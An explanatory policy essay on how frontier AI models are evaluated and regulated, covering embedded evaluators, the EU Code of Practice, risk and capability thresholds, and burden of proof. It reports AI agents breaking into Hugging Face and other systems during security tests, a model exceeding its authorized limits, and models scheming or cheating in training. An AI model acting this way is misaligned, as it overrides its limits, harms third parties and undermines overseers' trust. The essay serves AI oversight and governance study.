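According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), signatories of the Code of Practice must supplement their own model tests with tests by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators."

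The Code lets a developer skip external evaluation of a given systemic risk in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe in that respect as a comparable model that has already gone through the full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

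The developer makes the safety comparison itself, so a mistake there can remove the outside check that might have caught it. Use of the exception for failed searches could also become common if demand for evaluators grows faster than supply. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so a developer might argue that letting evaluators query the finished model is enough.

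The AI Office is defining "qualified" and "independent" for evaluators. It plans to score them on both qualities, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organizations discussed a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and the AI Office published a report on the discussion on 21 October. Evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

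Participants generally liked the proposal but raised some concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its answers are its current views and may change as the field develops.

An evaluator's independence is hard to score from its finances because it can depend on a developer for more than money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, is part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A score based on fees would rate METR as far more independent than Faculty, even though neither could do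 this work if developers stopped giving it access.

Conflicts of interest that concern individuals are easier to deal with. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company under review.

Even with a good scoring system, a developer could choose the most lenient evaluator with a passing score. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed a remedy for this "evaluator shopping" in June 2026. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system that both rates and assigns evaluators. Assignment would matter more than the rating, because evaluators would have less reason to please developers who don't choose them.

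### Embedded evaluation

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, uses this definition and cites a white paper by the research organization GovAI as an example of the approach.

An outsider who tests a finished model can report, for example, that it tampers with its instructions in 3% of runs. An embedded evaluator could also find out whether the company had seen this behaviour during training, what it changed in response and whether its monitoring detected it. METR proposes that incident investigations include reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

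In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to give outside evaluators access to their companies. Amodei's plan would give outside teams desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of the internal risk staff, and let them publish what they found (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Altman also promised "employee-like access".

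Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month in a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Reuters reports that the signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide adds that evaluators want to exclude anyone who does other significant business with the company under review. Faculty would have trouble meeting that condition.

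Anthropic has come closest to keeping its promise in its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

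Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier have publication rights similar to METR's. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions.

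OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The details come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two have tentatively agreed on a broader study of monitoring.
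- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

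Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four teams will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the teams seem able to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

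By the Commission's definition, the arrangement at OpenAI is closer to four separate audits than to embedded evaluation. The audits could still be very useful because Apollo and METR will see training records that outsiders rarely see. But these teams may miss the worst problem if it lies outside the agreed topics.

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its call, the Commission asks how long evaluators should stay, who should settle disputes over scope, and on what grounds a developer may delay or redact a report. It cites Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions as examples of what a proposal could cover. The answers could eventually affect how the AI Office interprets "appropriate" access under the Code.

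### Secrecy, capture and scarce experts

The companies worry mainly that embedded evaluators will take trade secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Its sources said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over reports. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

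Redaction only partly solves the problem, because a secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, a new training method may be both a company's most valuable idea and the reason its model has learned to cheat. If the report leaves the method out, readers can't judge its conclusion. A regulator could require the company to send it the full report in confidence, and to state in the public version what was removed and whether the omission affects the findings.

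Capture is a subtler danger, because an honest evaluator can still soften a report in order to be invited back. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls.

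Employees may also become reluctant to talk, which would make employee-like access much less useful. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

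METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report shows that evaluators who depend on a company for access can still disagree with it in public. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with the company could further reduce the pressure to agree with it, and the AI Office plans to discuss both ideas. A legal right of entry would reduce that pressure even more. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would give testers embedded access without letting the developer dismiss them.

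The shortage of experts is harder to fix. The security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compared METR's team with the much larger groups of examiners that regulators place in big banks, and warned that a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

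Embedding evaluators in companies would take fewer people than assigning a new team to each model. If six people spent four months on each of 30 models above the compute threshold every year, the work would occupy 60 people full time, and the AI Office has 40 safety staff. Placing six permanent evaluators at each of the five leading developers would take 30 people, who could follow every model those companies train. Models from other developers would get shorter tests.

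More evaluators won't help much if their methods are poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about behaviour outside the tested settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). This is a reason to give evaluators records of how models behave in real use inside the company.

### Why a test before release can come too late

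OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the company's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July also happened during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that one of the models was internal. METR has since also been investigating these incidents.

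The harm in these cases came from testing, so a check just before a public release would not have prevented it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it the chance to use them, so the test is only as safe as the environment it runs in. Outsiders should therefore check the containment and monitoring, including whether someone will notice an escape quickly, before the first test in which a capable model acts on its own.

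Companies also use new models internally before they release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about models that have privileged access to a company's systems and help automate its AI research. Such a model could cause harm without being released. AI Frontiers calls it a crucial gap that the Code doesn't cover purely internal models, though a Commission official has since argued that the AI Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

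ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has ruled on the allegation. If the figure is even roughly right, an evaluator who looked only at models ready for release would miss most of the relevant history.

A late test may also miss problems that began in training. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version are not enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. It wants third parties to examine earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model that now passes every test may have cheated openly halfway through training, and the training record would show whether the developer removed the tendency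 or only its visible signs. Apollo plans to do such assessments itself, so it has a stake in promoting the idea, but METR's study of OpenAI's reinforcement learning run follows similar reasoning.

If a test takes two weeks and the launch is ten days away, the developer must delay the launch or cut the test short, and it may already have promised the model to customers.

A compute threshold allows an earlier start, because developers can estimate training compute in advance. The model in the earlier example crossed the EU's threshold on day 15 of a 90-day run. A regulator could check security and containment before day 1. Tests at the threshold and at each later doubling of training compute would then fall on days 15, 30 and 60, with another at the end of the run. A fuller assessment would come before the company gave the model to its own staff, and another before release.

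Outsiders wouldn't need to run all of these tests. The developer could run those done during training and give an external evaluator the right to examine the records and repeat any test that looked doubtful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The higher levels make the most sense for the few companies whose models could do serious damage before release.

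### Testing again after release

Some changes that should prompt a developer to retest a released model happen outside the company. AISI lists new agent software, new ways to draw out a model's abilities and new ways around its safeguards.

Different changes call for different tests, so a developer doesn't have to start from the beginning every time.

| What happens | What may have changed | What to test again |
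|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Its abilities and tendencies | Both |
| The developer adds tools or allows more computation per task | What the model can do in practice | Long tasks that use the new features |
| Someone publishes better agent software | What users can get out of the model | Tasks that the model narrowly failed |
| Someone finds a way round the safeguards | The protection, but not the ability | The safeguards |
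| The developer plans to publish the weights | Who can use the model, and whether any filter still works | The model without refusals, before publication |
| A serious incident occurs | Confidence in the earlier assessment | Every assumption that the incident contradicts |

Developers often improve a model in small steps, so a rule that considers each update separately can miss a large total gain. Suppose a new evaluation is due whenever an update raises the success rate on a dangerous task by at least 5 percentage points. Ten updates of 2 points each would raise it by 20 points without triggering an evaluation. If the rule instead compared each new version with the last fully evaluated one, the third update would trigger an evaluation.

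Assessments on fixed dates are a useful backstop because they can catch changes that nobody noticed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) takes this approach. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies instead of individual models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company has a new release. Anthropic's June proposal would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months.

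A developer will usually be the first to know when its model gets new training or tools, but outside researchers may find a way around the model's safeguards before the developer does. Those researchers need a way to report what they find to the regulator as well as to the developer, because the developer may prefer to fix the flaw and keep its old assessment. In the EU, they could take the evidence to the scientific panel.

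## How evaluation results can be tied to required safeguards

There are three main ways to decide what a developer must do about evaluation results. A fixed rule sets in advance which safeguard a particular result requires. A risk threshold requires the developer to add safeguards of its choice until the estimated risk is acceptable. Under case-by-case judgement, a regulator or the company's leaders decide after considering everything they know about the model. Most real systems combine these methods, which fail in different ways.

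### Fixed rules

METR's example framework sets requirements for a model that succeeds at least half the time on eight-hour hacking tasks. Before developing such a model, a company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

A fixed rule works best when the test closely resembles the danger and the safeguard would do little harm if the test turned out to be wrong. The developer knows in advance which safeguards a bad result will require, so it can build them, such as identity checks, while the model is still in training. Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder to dismiss a bad result afterwards.

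The main weakness is that testing methods change faster than rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set many specific requirements. A year later, the company listed those it had not met to the letter, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with what they considered a stronger test, although on one reading they should have amended the policy first. Both breaches improved the testing. But some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation techniques, a lapse that fixed rules are meant to prevent. Anthropic then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and stopped specifying the tests in advance.

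### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold avoids naming a test at all. If the estimated risk is above the limit, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again.

Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for setting limits on risk. The same unit, such as expected deaths, can apply to both hacking and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds set separately for each may allow far more risk in one field than in the other. Developers can meet a risk limit with safeguards invented after the regulator set it. Fixing the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to see the risk estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

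The main weakness is that risk estimates for AI depend largely on expert judgement, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to estimate a low risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among experts, so that one estimates how much a model helps people acquire a pathogen, another estimates how much it helps them release the pathogen, and no single expert determines the overall figure. Companies also lack the intelligence that governments have on potential attackers.

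Choosing the limit is difficult too. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues reviewed, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. How strict a limit is also depends on which risks it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI developer could apply the whole limit separately to each of twenty hacking scenarios, every scenario might fall below the limit while their combined risk far exceeded it.

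Finally, the regulator has to choose a baseline for measuring the risk. For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think the threshold should usually apply to the increase in risk the model causes. But if each company compares its model with those it expects from its competitors, every company can find that its model adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

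### Letting risk set the line and capability trigger it

Koessler and colleagues would have companies base decisions on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. A capability threshold chosen without any risk estimate may be too high or too low, so the company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high.

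Suppose society will accept at most one extra successful attack on a hospital each year. Suppose also that, according to the risk model, an AI model that always succeeded at a certain hacking task would lead to two extra attacks a year, and the number of attacks rises in proportion to the success rate. The capability threshold is then a success rate of 50%. Once this threshold is set, evaluators only have to test the model on the task.

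Any error in the risk model carries over to the threshold. If a perfect hacker would lead to four extra attacks a year, the threshold should be 25%, but someone who reads only "50%" in a framework can't tell how uncertain that number is. Koessler and colleagues would therefore consider expert judgement, general principles of safe design and the benefits of the capability, as well as the risk estimate, when setting the threshold.

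They also see a limited direct role for risk estimates, partly because a capability threshold may become outdated. Exceeding a risk threshold could oblige the company to run deeper evaluations or to notify its board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. They would give risk estimates more weight if the estimates became more reliable.

### Case-by-case judgement

Judgement is most useful when evaluators find a danger that no rule covers, or when good tests give conflicting results. A panel can read the records of a failed run and see that the model was one step from success, which can't be seen from a score of zero.

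The weakness of leaving the decision to a company's leaders is that they may prefer one answer. They usually have to decide just before a launch, when delay costs them most, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they would have decided differently about a less valuable model. Some companies keep this discretion even where they have thresholds. According to a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, xAI's framework allows for the possibility that a model's benefits outweigh the risks found with a benchmark. The company might therefore do nothing differently when a model exceeds a threshold.

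### The Code of Practice step by step

The EU's Code of Practice combines thresholds fixed in advance with a good deal of judgement. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. For each systemic risk, a developer that has signed the Code goes through these steps:

1. It defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. A developer might put one hacking tier at tasks that take an expert an hour and the next at tasks that take eight.
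2. It describes in general terms which mitigations each tier calls for, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.
3. It sets acceptance criteria, which means explaining how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.
4. It adds a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the test, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people may get round.
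5. It decides whether to proceed. If the risk is not acceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment.
6. It gives the AI Office a detailed justification, including the margin it used and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

The Code requires developers to use tiers for the four risks it specifies, which include cyberattacks and weapons. For other risks, developers may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

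The Code also contains at least one simple fixed rule. A developer doesn't have to secure a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model with published weights. This is sensible, since a thief could download the other model instead. But the Code's wording is unclear about whether the rule applies when the developer's model is worse in general but better at biology.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk shortly before a release. This is only partly true, because a developer can update its framework if it records what changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A developer could therefore raise a tier a month before a launch. The AI Office would find out and could object, but the public might not find out, since developers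 have to publish summaries only under limited conditions (CSET, 2025).

The Code doesn't set the size of the safety margin. It also doesn't specify what to do when a result could fall on either side of a tier boundary, so each developer decides that for itself.

### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The details for Google DeepMind come from the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which covers the September 2025 framework but takes some points from the previous version.

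| Developer and level | Evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Evaluations and other evidence; no fixed score | Filters, access controls, constant testing for ways round them, and protection of the weights |
| Anthropic, CB-2: replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | The same | At least the CB-1 safeguards, applied to more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
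| Anthropic, automated research: replaces its research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Cost comparisons and trends in capability | Security research, logging of all critical AI development work, and outside review of its risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | Automated and in-depth evaluations, which an internal group reviews | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
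| OpenAI, Critical | The same | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | The company's own evaluations, with alert thresholds | A response plan that internal councils approve |

OpenAI's levels look most like fixed rules, since reaching one always calls for safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. A forum critique of the framework's 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, while responding to the evidence about Astra.

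Anthropic has moved away from lists of required controls because it found them too rigid. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, much as in a safety case. The company's own plan is more concrete but less ambitious. For a model at CB-2, it recommends that developers make theft and misuse unlikely to succeed even for well-resourced attackers, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as those for CB-1.

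Insiders make the decisions at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. The board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers, but a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision. In late 2025, Google DeepMind intended to tell governments when a model reached a critical level, while OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company.

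### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic has concluded that its leading models reached CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The two findings about Mythos 5 are compatible because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. The model must enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon must also be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model could save such a team months of work and still not meet this definition because it couldn't replace the specialist.

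No score can settle whether a model "can functionally substitute" for an expert, so the definition leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic revised the definition on 26 May to "better track the threat model of concern", two weeks before it published its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of it. The revision may have been a real improvement, and Mythos 5 might have fallen short of the old definition too. Anthropic also disclosed the change in its public changelog. Still, when a developer rewrites a threshold shortly before applying it to an important model, outsiders have to trust both its reasons for the change and its judgement of the model.

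The CB-1 finding had a clearer effect, because the filters and access controls are in place. This kind of threshold is more useful to a regulator because the safeguards are specific enough for an inspector to check.

### The pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still fairly strict. The company could deploy a model if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were ready. But the company could use interim measures if it needed time to put the full safeguards in place.

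In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while the others continue, it said, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

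Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it clearly has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Both promises cover only models that have crossed the automated-research threshold, so a model that reached CB-2 but not that threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic has said it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

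OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. These clauses make each company's safeguards depend partly on what the others do, which is the baseline problem in practice. A legal minimum for every developer would remove much of this reason for weakening safeguards.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

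Nine months later, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can hold back without a rule that forces it to. But regulators, investors and rivals deciding whether to slow down too could have predicted a pause more easily under the old pledge than under the new policy, and Anthropic can end this pause when it chooses.

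### A release that OpenAI stopped

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal safety tests.

This finding concerned propensity, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical levels measure capability. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model, with safeguards, so a fixed rule based only on capability might have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 with the same safeguards. Instead, people reviewed the model's behaviour, judged it unacceptable and stopped the release.

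If OpenAI wrote a fixed rule for this, such as no release if a model exceeds its authority in more than 1% of test runs, the result could depend heavily on the instructions used in the test. In the earlier AISI experiment on GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence of instructions prevented most of the attacks. A developer could therefore pass by writing clearer instructions in the test than its customers write in practice. Judgement is probably the better method for propensities, at least until regulators have standard tests that resemble ordinary use.

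The case also shows the limits of relying on judgement, because outsiders don't know how often GPT-6.1 overstepped or what rate OpenAI would have accepted. OpenAI gave up a launch, so the decision wasn't simply the convenient choice. But it came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another incident would have been unusually damaging. We can therefore infer little about how OpenAI would respond to a similar result if there had been no recent incident.

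### One uncertain result under each method

Suppose a capability threshold requires misuse filters and identity checks once a model succeeds at a hacking task at least 50% of the time. Evaluators run the task ten times, and the model succeeds four times. The best estimate of its success rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 74%. The upper end is the success rate $p$ at which a model would succeed four times or fewer in only 2.5% of such tests:

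$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.74$$

A model whose true success rate was 50% would also succeed four times or fewer in about 38% of such tests, so the result is weak evidence that this model is below the threshold.

Under a fixed rule that uses the best estimate, the model needs no safeguards, because the 40% estimate is below the 50% threshold. If the developer must rule out a rate of 50% or more, the model needs safeguards, because the upper end of the range is 74%. If the regulator must prove that the rate is above 50%, the model doesn't need them, because the lower end is 12%. The developer could also add a safety margin by lowering the threshold to 35% to allow for weak elicitation. The safeguards would then apply, because the 40% estimate is above the new threshold.

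The risk threshold given earlier is one extra hospital attack a year, and under the risk model a perfect hacker leads to two. The estimate is therefore $2 \times 0.40 = 0.8$ extra attacks a year, which is acceptable. The ends of the interval give about 0.2 and 1.5, so the interval again includes values on both sides of the threshold.

This method also shows how strong the safeguards have to be. Filters that stopped a third of the attacks would bring even the upper figure of 1.5 down to the limit. If a perfect hacker might lead to four extra attacks a year, the upper figure doubles to about 3 and the filters would have to stop two thirds of the attacks, whereas the fixed rule requires the same filters in both cases.

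A panel judging case by case might learn that the model ran out of time in two of the six failed runs, and that its predecessor succeeded only once in ten. Both facts suggest danger. But the developer will offer the model only through a service that it monitors, and other models have similar scores. Two sensible panels could disagree about this evidence if one starts by asking for proof of safety and the other for proof of danger. The first will probably require the safeguards until someone runs more tests, and the second probably won't.

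| Method | Use the best estimate | Developer must rule out the danger | Regulator must prove the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule at 50% | No safeguards (40%) | Safeguards (up to 74%) | No safeguards (as low as 12%) |
| Limit of one extra attack a year | No safeguards (0.8) | Safeguards (up to 1.5) | No safeguards (as low as 0.2) |
| Case-by-case judgement | Could go either way | Probably safeguards | Probably no safeguards |

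For this model, the burden of proof matters more than the choice of method.

More runs can resolve some of these cases. If the model still succeeded 40% of the time after 200 runs, the interval would shrink to about 33% to 47%, and the model would need no safeguards under any of the three rules for the 50% threshold. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network, the extra 190 runs would cost about $32,000. But the closer a model's success rate is to 50%, the more runs it takes, so some cases will always remain unresolved. A model that succeeds 48% of the time would need roughly 2,400 runs to bring the upper end of the interval below 50%.

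The rule also has to specify how many runs count. Suppose a regulator uses the best estimate, and a developer may repeat the ten-run test and submit whichever result it likes. A model with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of scoring below the threshold on one test, but a 76% chance of doing so at least once in three tests. To prevent this, the regulator can set the number of runs beforehand and require the developer to report all of them.

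Anthropic's automated-research threshold presents the same difficulty in practice. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of AI's contribution. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is just short of doubling, and its uncertainty interval extends well above two. The two measures differ somewhat, because Anthropic compares the new pace with the fastest pace that developers sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

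Anthropic has changed the burden of proof for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that confidently ruling out its automated-research threshold of the time was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under version 3.4 of the policy, that threshold counts as crossed if Anthropic determines that it has been. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, stated on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If the report is correct, the new wording has not stopped Anthropic from acting, but it does let the company wait for stronger evidence first.

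### Who should set the levels

Some people want developers to write and publish their own thresholds, as California and New York allow, because knowledge changes so quickly. Anthropic's changelog supports this view. The company published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some of the changes corrected mistakes. For example, the first version would have required stronger safeguards for a model with a fairly basic ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later decided that this ability did not justify stronger safeguards and made it a trigger for further testing instead. A legislature would probably have taken years to correct the same mistake.

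The same changelog also supports the case for having regulators set minimum levels. Anthropic has revised the automated-research threshold repeatedly, most recently in July 2026. That revision specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating, but no outsider had to agree before the change took effect.

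When companies write their own thresholds, a company can also write none, unless a law requires them. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk society should accept, because the public bears the harm. Raman and colleagues want governments, companies, researchers and civil society to deliberate over the thresholds together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks, and 16 companies promised to set their own. The EU's Code, published a year later, still lets developers define the tiers. Even Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge whether each developer's safety argument is adequate, with similar standards of evidence across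 countries.

Regulators could set an acceptable level of risk and let companies work out the matching capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think this would encourage companies to find cheaper and better safeguards. But regulators would then have to check each company's risk estimates and perhaps make their own, which would be hard for the AI Office's small safety staff. If regulators instead set the capability thresholds and specified the safeguards for each, the rules would be easier to enforce but would need more frequent revision.

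The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle is too slow for a list of approved hacking tests, some of which become useless within months. It is probably fast enough for decisions about how much harm is acceptable, who bears the burden of proof and whether a developer may discard bad runs, because these don't depend on the latest model. A regulator could fix those decisions by law and let developers propose the tests, subject to the regulator's approval. Developers could still replace outdated tests quickly, but they could no longer decide what an uncertain result means.
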